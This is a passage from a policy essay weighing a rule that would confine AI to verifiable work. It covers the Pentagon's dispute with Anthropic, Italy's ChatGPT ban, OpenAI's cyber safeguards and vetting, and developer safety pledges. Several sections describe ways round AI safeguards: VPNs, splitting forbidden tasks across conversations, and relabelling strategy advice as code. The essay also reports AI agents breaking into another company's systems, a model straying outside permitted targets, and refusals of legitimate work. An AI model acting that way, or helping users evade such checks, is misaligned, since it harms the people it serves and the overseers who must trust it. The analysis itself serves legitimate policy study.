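Replacing the software took much longer. A Pentagon memo of 5 March gave departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* gives a final deadline of 30 September. Trade associations told the court that contractors had to rebuild products that relied on Claude. Freedom Bunker, again citing CNBC, says the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. If a state has already built its systems around one developer's model, that developer's withdrawal might therefore delay a use by some months.

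A developer that no rival can match has more leverage. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model especially good at finding and fixing weaknesses in software. The California court cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying it around that time, while the government was still defending its claim that Anthropic was a danger to national security. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment".

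These events don't show whether the two uses that Anthropic refused went ahead with another supplier. The Pentagon has said it did not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If that is true, the Pentagon wanted permission for uses it had no plans to carry out, and Anthropic refused to give it. A contract in which another developer accepts all lawful uses would give the Pentagon that permission, but it would not show that the Pentagon had used that developer's model to spy on Americans or choose whom to kill. Better evidence would be a record of which systems used the replacement model and whether a person approved each strike.

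### How a confinement rule would differ

Anthropic excluded certain uses because they could do harm and because Claude was unreliable at them. A confinement rule would allow or exclude uses according to whether someone can check the output, so its exclusions would differ from Anthropic's.

| Use | Terms Anthropic offered | Moderate confinement rule |
|---|---|---|
| Find weaknesses in an enemy's software | Allow | Allows |
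| Judge a rival's intentions from intelligence reports | Allow | Forbids |
| Plan how to win a campaign | Allow | Forbids |
| Match Americans' phone and travel records on a mass scale | Forbid | Allows if people can cheaply check the matches |
| Choose and strike targets with no person deciding | Forbid | Forbids, because nobody checks before the strike |

The second and third rows cover much of what a general staff does. If the Pentagon would not accept two exclusions for things it said it didn't plan to do, it would be very unlikely to let a supplier forbid work it does every day. The fourth row is a problem for the rule's supporters because a government could comply with the rule and still use AI to watch its own citizens. A developer that wanted to prevent both kinds of harm would need the rule as well as exclusions for specific uses.

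Officials have also described Anthropic's limits as wider than they were. Michael said in November that Anthropic's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development. RedState reports that Anthropic allowed weapons development, and according to the California order, the company had agreed to drop all its limits except the two exclusions. A confinement rule would be harder to describe accurately than two named uses, so such disagreements would probably be worse.

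Enforcing the rule against a military customer would be harder still. The two exclusions for Claude Gov, the version for national security work, existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what officials asked the model. The software gave each request a risk score, but it could not block requests, and Anthropic had no access to the scores. Under this arrangement, an officer could ask for a war plan without Anthropic knowing. The Pentagon would have to police the rule itself, and it would have an incentive to interpret the rule loosely.

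The alternative is to train the model to refuse hard-to-verify work, so that the rule applies even where the developer can't see. This would be technically difficult, because whether an answer can be checked depends on who is asking. For example, an analyst can check a translation only with access to the original recording. The model would also sometimes refuse permitted work, as the commercial version of Claude did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

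The D.C. Circuit treated trained refusals as manipulation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. That reasoning could apply to any developer whose model refuses something the Pentagon considers necessary. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the full court leaves the ruling in place, a developer that trained a confinement rule into its models would risk losing business from the Pentagon and from its contractors' military work.

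## Two limits on use in practice: Italy's ChatGPT ban and the cyber limits on GPT-6 Astra

Ordinary users can get round a developer's rules, even though they can't threaten it as the Pentagon threatened Anthropic. Nobody knows how many would get round a confinement rule, because no state or developer has imposed one, but two narrower limits give some idea. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, which took ChatGPT offline in Italy. In 2026 OpenAI withheld the most dangerous hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra from the public.

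### Four weeks without ChatGPT

The Italian authority's president issued an urgent order on 30 March 2023. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) cites as its legal ground Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. That article lets a regulator restrict a company's use of personal data. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) lists two further complaints, that ChatGPT gave out false information about people and that it had no age check although OpenAI meant it for users over 13.

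The order applied to OpenAI, not to Italian users. It took effect as soon as the company received it, and OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The authority then offered to suspend the order if OpenAI took the required measures by 30 April (Garante Privacy, *ChatGPT*). OpenAI addressed the complaints and restored the service on 28 April, four weeks after blocking it.

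The order was very effective at making the company act. Its effect on users is harder to establish, and the best-known study of it produced two different answers.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the activity of over 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France before and after the ban. The study's main measure was whether a user published a release, a finished version of a program that others can download. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the daily chance of a release fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Broader measures of output showed no clear change, and neither did releases by users who listed no organisation.

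*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), the larger study that replaced this one, followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and measured more kinds of work. It found no detectable change in overall output, although Italian users became about a third less likely to close an issue (a reported bug or request) on a given day. Less experienced users, those with accounts opened in 2017 or later, were about 10 per cent more likely to do recorded work in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted a larger share of their suggested changes.

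One explanation is that the ChatGPT of early 2023 gave beginners code with errors they couldn't recognise. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52 per cent of its answers to programming questions were wrong and users overlooked the errors 39 per cent of the time. They can't rule out that ChatGPT was simply a distraction.

*Beyond Code* (2025) found that Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7 per cent immediately after the ban began. The paper notes that evasion lowers such estimates. If half of the affected developers had got round the block without losing any productivity, a block that nobody evaded would have reduced productivity by about 17 per cent. Published results range from a halving of releases to no overall change, so the ban is poor evidence of what a confinement rule would cost. It was also brief, and programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that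 ran on OpenAI's technology.

The evidence of evasion is the same in both versions of Kreitmeir and Raschky's study. They used trends in other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban. On the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 percentage points higher than expected on Google's scale. The increase faded over the next three days, as it would if people had found what they needed. Use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to a network that hides users' locations, rose by roughly a tenth over the week. Both measures suggest that many people tried to reach ChatGPT, but neither shows how many succeeded.

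### Scientists in blocked countries, and employees

OpenAI has blocked ChatGPT for much longer in China, Russia, Iran and some other countries. Early versions required an internet address and a phone number from a permitted country. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) looked for signs of ChatGPT use in papers that scientists had posted online before peer review. They had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts, then trained a program to tell the polished versions from the originals, partly by words such as "delve" that ChatGPT overused.

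By August 2023, the program detected ChatGPT in about 22 per cent of papers from China and 11 per cent of papers from countries with legal access. The difference appeared before the first major Chinese chatbot opened to the public. Scientists in China may have needed more help with English, so Bao and colleagues also made a comparison limited to Asian countries where English isn't an official language. Use was still about 2 percentage points higher where ChatGPT was blocked.

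This doesn't mean blocking increased use. Over 80 per cent of the papers from blocked countries came from China, which may differ from South Korea or Japan in other ways, and the program inferred use from wording alone. Without the block, Chinese use might have been even higher. But more than a fifth of papers showed signs of ChatGPT despite the block, so it clearly didn't keep people from using the product. Bao and colleagues describe a market in ready-made accounts, foreign phone numbers and relay services that grew up soon after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI tightened its checks in July 2024, after the period they studied, so evasion may have become harder since then.

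Employees can evade a rule more easily than these scientists did. They can use their own phones, and an employer who sees only the finished memo may never know. Bao and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by the software company Salesforce in which more than half of those using generative AI at work used tools their employers hadn't approved. Some of those employers probably had no rule yet, so not all of this was disobedience. But people may also hesitate to admit unapproved use in a survey.

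Catching such use afterwards is difficult. When Bao and colleagues tested two commercial AI detectors on scientific abstracts, the detectors often missed ChatGPT's changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many companies ban VPNs and Tor on company devices. Such bans mostly move the use to private devices and home networks. Employees can also break a rule by accident, as the English prosecutor apparently did with an AI search answer.

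Users can get around a limit based on their location by using a VPN, but this doesn't work against a limit on what they may ask, because the developer can apply that limit to every request, wherever it comes from.

### How OpenAI limits Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classed Astra as its first model with "Critical" cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI means that Astra, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

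OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several layers of protection in the public version of the model. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests. It also uses separate programs to watch for misuse, and it looks for abuse afterwards. Accounts it considers risky get refusals on a wider range of requests, and some monitoring covers multiple conversations so that a user can't easily split a forbidden task into innocent-looking parts.

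In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get round its rules, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5 per cent chance of success, eight attempts would give an attacker a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. The other layers are meant partly to detect such repeated attempts. OpenAI's tests can't show how well these safeguards work against determined attackers, and the limit is only a few months old.

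OpenAI gives the withheld functions to people it has vetted. The first testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, Fortune (2026) reports. OpenAI provides wider access through a programme called Daybreak, which has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue offers general models for defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically to find and exploit flaws, according to the Indian Express article *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6-Cyber, expands Daybreak initiative with 2 new tiers*. In November OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra, to the Red tier.

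Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that to get into that tier, companies have to prove their identity and accept limits on how they use the model. OpenAI also assesses their intended uses and security practices. Individual researchers need an invitation, an identity check, a legal declaration and a physical security key. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that the system also checks whether the model's behaviour matches the user's permissions.

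OpenAI warns that its checks may interrupt legitimate work, including some that has little to do with security. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* gives OpenAI's figures for how an earlier generation handled a set of requests typical of people who defend computer systems. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5 per cent of them, or 2 per cent with Daybreak Blue access, while the specially trained GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 per cent. If those figures are right, a defender outside the Red tier lost nearly all help with that kind of work.

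But OpenAI can still sell vetted customers the cyber capabilities it withholds from the public, and Fortune reports that the company regards sales for defensive security as critical income. The limit therefore suits OpenAI commercially, whereas refusing to sell strategic advice to anyone would not.

### Why the cyber limit may hold

OpenAI can vet its cyber customers because there aren't many of them. It says "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). If there were 5,000 and each took two hours to vet, five full-time employees could do it in a year.

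Legal advice has far more legitimate users. A developer could check lawyers against a register, since states already license them, but around 11 million civil cases a year in American state courts involve somebody who can't afford a lawyer. Vetting one person in each of those cases would take about 11,000 employees, and they would have nothing obvious to check, because anyone can have a dispute with a landlord. The legitimate users of advice on business strategy include every shopkeeper and manager, and no register of them exists.

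Dangerous cyber requests are also fairly easy to recognise. Somebody who wants a working attack on a web browser has to describe the browser, the flaw or the effect in technical terms that rarely come up elsewhere. A defender may need the same attack to test a repair, so OpenAI has to consider who is asking as well as what they ask. A request for legal advice often contains recognisable facts, such as a lease and an unpaid bill, but a user can get much the same help by asking how the law usually works. Strategic questions have no distinctive vocabulary. A manager might get strategic advice by asking for a summary of a market report, a better presentation or a spreadsheet.

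Users are more likely to evade a rule they think is pointless. Nearly everyone agrees that strangers shouldn't be able to break into hospitals and power stations, so most customers accept some inconvenience to prevent it, but The Vanguard USA relays a TechCrunch report that some security researchers think the limits on Daybreak Blue leave defenders worse off than attackers. People disagree much more about legal advice, which New York's legislators want to restrict and England's regulator has begun to license. Few people would see any harm in a chatbot writing a shopkeeper's plan for a second shop. The confinement rule would forbid the plan because an untrustworthy system might have written it, a danger the shopkeeper has never experienced and has little reason to take seriously.

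The comparison is also limited because vetting protects against malicious customers, whereas a confinement rule is mainly meant to protect people from the AI system itself. OpenAI has to deal with that danger separately, through training and monitoring. In one of OpenAI's tests without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went outside its permitted targets in 0.07 per cent of runs, compared with 5.51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Cyber. A confinement rule would also permit the work that OpenAI restricts, because attack code is easy to test.

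Vetting could still help with a moderate rule if the developer assessed people's ability to check the output. A hospital or an engineering firm might get access for a particular use after showing that it had competent reviewers and gave them enough time. This would be practical for a few thousand organisations but not for the general public.

### Strategy advice in the form of a program

Suppose a furniture retailer wants to know whether to open a second shop, sell online or buy a rival. Under a moderate rule, the AI system would have to refuse. The owner instead asks for a program that ranks the three options, with sensible criteria, weights and starting values, and tests to show that it works.

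The system chooses growth, low cost and safety as criteria and gives each option a score out of ten. The program multiplies each score by its criterion's weight and adds the results. The table shows the totals under two sets of weights.

| Option | Growth | Low cost | Safety | Total with weights of 50%, 20% and 30% | Total with weights of 30%, 20% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a second shop | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6.6 | 7.0 |
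| Sell online | 9 | 7 | 4 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Buy a rival | 8 | 2 | 5 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

With the first set of weights, the program recommends selling online, and with the second it recommends the shop. It passes all its tests either way, because they check only whether it multiplies, adds and sorts correctly. The strategic judgment is in the weights and scores, which the AI system supplied and nobody can easily check. An AI system could steer the company by choosing those numbers, without any error in the code.

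If the owner had supplied the weights and scores, the same program would be genuinely verifiable work. A rule could therefore require the user to provide every value that depends on judgment. The owner could get around this rule by asking in separate conversations how fast online furniture sales will grow and how risky a second shop is, then typing in the answers. Monitoring across conversations might catch this, but not if the owner used a different account or another developer's model for the estimates.

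Blocking programs that contain the system's own judgments would stop a lot of ordinary work. A delivery-planning program, for example, has to weigh fuel against time, and programmers often let the AI system pick a reasonable starting value for that balance. Suppose a developer gets a million programming requests a day, of which 1 per cent are relabelled strategy. A detector that caught 90 per cent of those and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the rest would stop 9,000 relabelled requests and 49,500 legitimate ones. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever legitimate requests greatly outnumber the others. When OpenAI wrongly refuses a security professional, it can send them to Daybreak. A developer enforcing a confinement rule would have no similar place to send the programmers behind 49,500 wrongly blocked requests a day.

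Users who relabelled a request would still have to know how to phrase it, and they would get a program's ranking, which is less useful than a conversation in which the adviser asks questions. A rule that stopped only direct requests might therefore considerably reduce the use of AI for strategy, as long as users had no easier way to get the advice.

### Open-weight models

Users have an easier way around such limits if an open-weight model is nearly as good. Epoch AI has estimated that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Astra came out in September 2026, so with a four-month lag, anyone could have a model of similar general ability by about January 2027. They wouldn't need a VPN, a false identity or careful phrasing, because the model's original developer couldn't monitor their requests.

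The lag in a particular field may differ from the four-month lag in general ability. In a more recent comparison of hacking ability, the testing company Vals AI had models attack imitation company networks, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. An open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek completed 73 per cent of the tasks, and OpenAI's best restricted cyber model completed 81 per cent. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol.

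The models in this test followed multi-step instructions, which is probably easier than finding unknown flaws in well-protected software. International Business Times Australia reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop attacks on 588 previously unknown flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system, although outsiders have done little to verify this. So the restricted model may be further ahead on the hardest and most dangerous work than an 8-point difference suggests. For more routine attacks, OpenAI's limit already seems to withhold rather little.

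Under a confinement rule, a company that couldn't get strategic advice from the best closed model could ask an open-weight model about four months behind it, and for most questions it might hardly notice the difference. The rule would then be only a small burden on the company, but the company would still be acting on advice that nobody could check, from a system with fewer safeguards.

The rule would also confine each new ability for only about four months, assuming open-weight models stayed that far behind closed ones. If developers needed two years to learn how to make AI systems trustworthy and followed the rule throughout, open-weight models would by then match everything closed models could do by month 20. The delay might be worth having if it were used to build defences, as OpenAI intends with its early access for people who protect computer systems. It is much less clear what a similar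 delay would achieve in law or management, where nobody can repair in advance the decisions that bad advice might spoil.

Whether the lag stays at four months depends on developers who have not accepted a confinement rule. CBS News reports in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that researchers think China's embrace of open-weight models is helping it catch up with the United States, which gives Chinese developers a reason to keep publishing them. A developer can change the terms of a closed model overnight, as OpenAI did when it blocked Italy, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A confinement rule would therefore have to bind those developers before they published, and no single company can make its rivals agree to that.

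## Promises among developers: from Anthropic's pause pledge to the White House accord

A developer that kept to a confinement rule would want its rivals to promise to do the same. Developers have made several public promises about dangerous AI since 2023. None limits the kind of work AI may do, but they give some idea of how long companies keep a costly promise that nobody can enforce.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

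In September 2023 Anthropic (2023) published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a plan for handling catastrophic risks. It defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous germs, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Level 3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, and required security that would probably stop criminals without state backing from stealing them. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't meet the requirements for the level it was reaching.

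Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective computing power, which accounts for better training methods, grew fourfold. The tests were meant to give a warning before the model became truly dangerous. If the warning came before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop.

In a footnote, Anthropic said that it would not be acceptable for its models to pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models did. It allowed an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to a British government proposal, called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and said the company was adopting the policy unilaterally.

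Anthropic widened the exception a year later. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company still promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But a new clause, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, let it lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

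### Terms that depend on competitors

Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's promises to delay depend on what competitors do and cover only "highly capable" models. For now, that means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
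| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Try hard to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table leaves out what may be the most likely case, in which Anthropic is level with a rival whose safeguards are weak. Anthropic is then free to continue. Whatever its rivals do, it still promises to keep its Level 3 protections and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July.

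Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial didn't show that the risk was high either, and more powerful models appeared before such studies finished. The federal government had also shown little interest in safety rules, and one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND describes the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

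Holden Karnofsky, who had written about limited AI in 2022, joined Anthropic full-time in 2025 and led the revision. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he says the pledge was distorting the company's judgment. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed the next threshold, it would have had to pause, which would have badly damaged the company and done the public little good. He says staff felt enormous pressure to find that the model hadn't crossed it, though he doesn't think they made any unreasonable decisions. A confinement rule would put similar pressure on whoever decided which uses counted as verifiable work, because each use they excluded would cost their employer sales.

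Critics reply that people had relied on the pledge. thezvi quotes Oliver Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka argues that this impression made working there more socially acceptable. The 2024 clause applied only when a rival had passed a threshold or was about to, whereas Anthropic may now cross one first if it has no clear lead. thezvi credits the company for saying so openly, but argues that breaking the promise makes future agreements among developers and governments harder.

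Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, are more forgiving. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think an honest policy is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. Anthropic didn't weaken any safeguard already in place. But eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and Williams and Freund worry that some will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

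Their defence is persuasive for this pledge but discouraging for voluntary promises in general. Anthropic introduced its Level 3 safeguards in May 2025 at what it calls reasonable cost, then removed the expensive part of the policy before any model had triggered it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A confinement rule would probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars in sales from its first year, so the rule would immediately come under the same pressure from competitors.

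### Two developers and a promise

Suppose two developers each earn 100 a year without a confinement rule. The table gives what one of them earns in each case.

| | Rival confines | Rival doesn't confine |
|---|---|---|
| Developer confines | 60 | 40 |
| Developer doesn't confine | 148 | 100 |

If only one developer confines its AI to verifiable work, it loses 60, of which 48 goes to its rival as customers switch. If both do, customers can't buy the withheld uses from either, and each loses 40.

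A developer earns more by not confining, whatever its rival does. If the rival confines, the developer earns 60 by confining and 148 by not confining. If the rival doesn't confine, the developer earns 40 by confining and 100 by not confining.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares a slowdown to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by breaking an agreement, although both would be better off if both kept it. When the situation repeats, each side can deter the other from breaking the agreement by threatening to retaliate. Such a threat doesn't work here if the developers care only about profit, because if one developer retaliated by also ceasing to confine its AI, its rival would earn 100 instead of 60.

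The result changes if both developers also value safety. Suppose each values the lower risk of an AI disaster at 60 a year, but gets this benefit only when both comply, because one unconfined developer could still cause the disaster. Mutual restraint is now worth 120 to each. A developer that breaks the agreement gains 28 in the first year (148 instead of 120), then loses 20 in every later year because its rival stops confining too. If next year's payoff counts for a fraction d of this year's, keeping the agreement is worthwhile when

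20 × d / (1 − d) ≥ 28

which means d must be at least 0.58. An ordinary company that discounts the future by 10 per cent a year meets this condition easily. But if it also thinks there is an even chance each year that somebody will win the race for good, next year's payoff counts for only about 0.45, and the agreement fails.

The result also depends on how much the developers value safety. If the benefit is worth 45 instead of 60, d must be at least 0.90. If it is worth 40 or less, no amount of patience is enough. This benefit doesn't appear in a company's accounts, so investors may see only that restraint has cut earnings from 100 to 60.

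Karnofsky argues that today's race is not a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. In the example, such a company places no value on the safety benefit, so threatening to end the agreement would not deter it. With more than two developers, one such company may be enough to prevent a deal.

#### When the leader can afford to be careful

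Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman reached a related result in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down but also sets the chance that its AI will be safe. The team with the highest ability minus care wins.

If the teams know each other's abilities and think losing would be as bad as a disaster, the leader can take only as much care as its lead allows. A lead of 0.3 allows a care level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader took more care, its closest rival would do better by cutting corners and winning. If the teams thought losing was only half as bad as a disaster, the same lead would allow a care level of 0.6. Anthropic's new terms follow similar logic, since the first promises delay only while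 the company has a significant lead.

In the model, more teams and better information about rivals' abilities can each make disaster more likely. The effect of information is a reason for caution about auditors, who might reveal how close a competitor is. An auditor could avoid this problem by reporting only whether each developer had kept its promise.

#### Why limited tools may lose

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that AI systems which only advise people will lose to agents that act on their own. Agents don't have to wait for a person to approve each step. They can also learn better, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use their computing power.

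Gwern's argument applies only partly to a confinement rule. A confined developer could still use agents to write and test code, with a program doing the checking. But where a person has to check the output, the agent has to wait, and the timings from GDPval suggest that even a perfect model would then be less than four times as fast as an expert working alone. A rival that skipped the check could act much sooner. His argument suggests that the pressure to break a moderate rule would grow as agents improved, even if both developers had signed it sincerely.

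### Calls to slow down together

In 2026, Anthropic began asking for rules that would bind its rivals too. In June it proposed mandatory outside testing of the most capable models and a government agency that could block dangerous ones, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Felstead (2026) reports in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Anthropic also said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

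In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI researchers were among those who signed a letter that month, "Pacing the Frontier". One of them, Leo Gao, compared the coming acceleration of AI to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said developers had to coordinate to survive it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the break-in had forced the company to pause its own model training, Axios reports. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company also paused for two weeks in August the training meant to prepare its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until the end of that month. In September it announced another pause after further incidents, the Associated Press reported. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October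 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests.

OpenAI's two-week pause shows that developers sometimes accept costly restraint without an agreement. But OpenAI paused after its own systems had caused trouble, when continuing might have led to another break-in, and it decided for itself when to resume. The pause covered about 4 per cent of a year, whereas a confinement rule would require a developer to give up sales every week, including in years when nothing had gone wrong.

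In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He was worried by the Hugging Face attack and by AI's growing role in building its successors. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

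Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so they could check whether the company followed its own safety practices. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, governments would try to reach an understanding with China. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for the other developers.

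Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI.

Others objected because of who was asking. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that unrestrained competition is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the resulting rules would burden new companies more than established ones. It also questions the evaluators' independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine reports that some of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy,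 whose co-founder Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

The same article says Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If that figure is right, the evaluation would cost about 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. A company that can afford this might still refuse to give up a tenth or more of its sales over the evaluator's findings.

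### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine lists the four kinds of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

- Internal controls to monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to prevent unintended hacking.
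- An internal team to check that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
- An independent committee of the board to oversee the other three.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. AI Central, a newsletter critical of the companies, points out that the text uses "should" throughout and contains no penalties, deadlines or named auditors. It also argues that the signatories already had most of these controls and had publicly asked for stricter rules.

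The accord sets no deadlines, so no company could have missed one by December. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text states that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for such legislation and described what Anthropic had done voluntarily towards them.

A developer could follow the accord completely and still sell advice on whether to start a war. The four controls concern how a company monitors its models, and Amodei's plan concerns how quickly the models improve. Either could help enforce a confinement rule once there was agreement on which uses to forbid, since an evaluator already working inside the company could also examine how people use its models.

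### Changing the payoffs

In the two-developer example, an auditor helps by finding violations sooner. If a violation stays hidden for two years, the developer gains 28 twice before it loses anything, and d must be at least 0.76 for the agreement to hold. If an auditor finds it within six months, a d of 0.34 is enough. The auditor would have to examine actual conversations, because a developer could have excellent written procedures and still let its salespeople relabel strategy advice as software. It would also need the right to tell the other developer, which can't retaliate if only the violator's board hears about the violation.

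A penalty can work even if the developers are impatient. With the safety benefit included, a penalty of at least 28 makes complying worthwhile when the rival complies, provided violations are certain to be punished. If violations have only a one in four chance of being found, the penalty has to be at least 112, more than either developer earns in a normal year. If punishment is certain, a penalty above 60 would make complying the better choice whatever the rival did.

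Ordinary liability would rarely produce such penalties, because it usually requires proof of harm. A hospital may be able to trace an injury to faulty AI software, but a retailer that followed bad AI advice can seldom prove that it would have done better otherwise. Liability is therefore weakest for the work that a confinement rule would forbid. A law could instead make developers pay for breaking the rule, even without proof of harm.

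Insurers could charge less to developers that confine their AI to verifiable work, or require an audit before offering cover. This could work fairly well for common failures with modest losses, such as invented citations or a faulty invoice. But insurers have no past claims to help them price the risk of an AI system deliberately escaping human control, and the damage might exceed anything an insurer could pay. A developer might also go without insurance unless customers or the law required it.

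Large buyers may have more influence. If they withheld about a fifth of a lone violator's revenue (28 of the 148 it would otherwise earn), breaking the agreement would no longer pay. Five customers provide about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, so a few companies could matter a great deal. They would have to require confinement for all of a developer's customers, because a bank that only stopped its own staff from asking for strategy advice would not change how anyone else used the models. But many large buyers want the forbidden uses themselves, and in its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon used its buying power to demand fewer limits.

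### Antitrust law

An agreement among developers that made confinement work might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but when competitors agree to limit output, courts ordinarily condemn the agreement without considering the reasons for it. Felstead argues that a court could treat a joint pause this way. A promise by two developers to stop selling legal and strategic advice would carry the same risk, because they would be agreeing to withhold a product.

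A court that did consider the reasons might still reject safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding. The association said price competition would lead to dangerous work, but the court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

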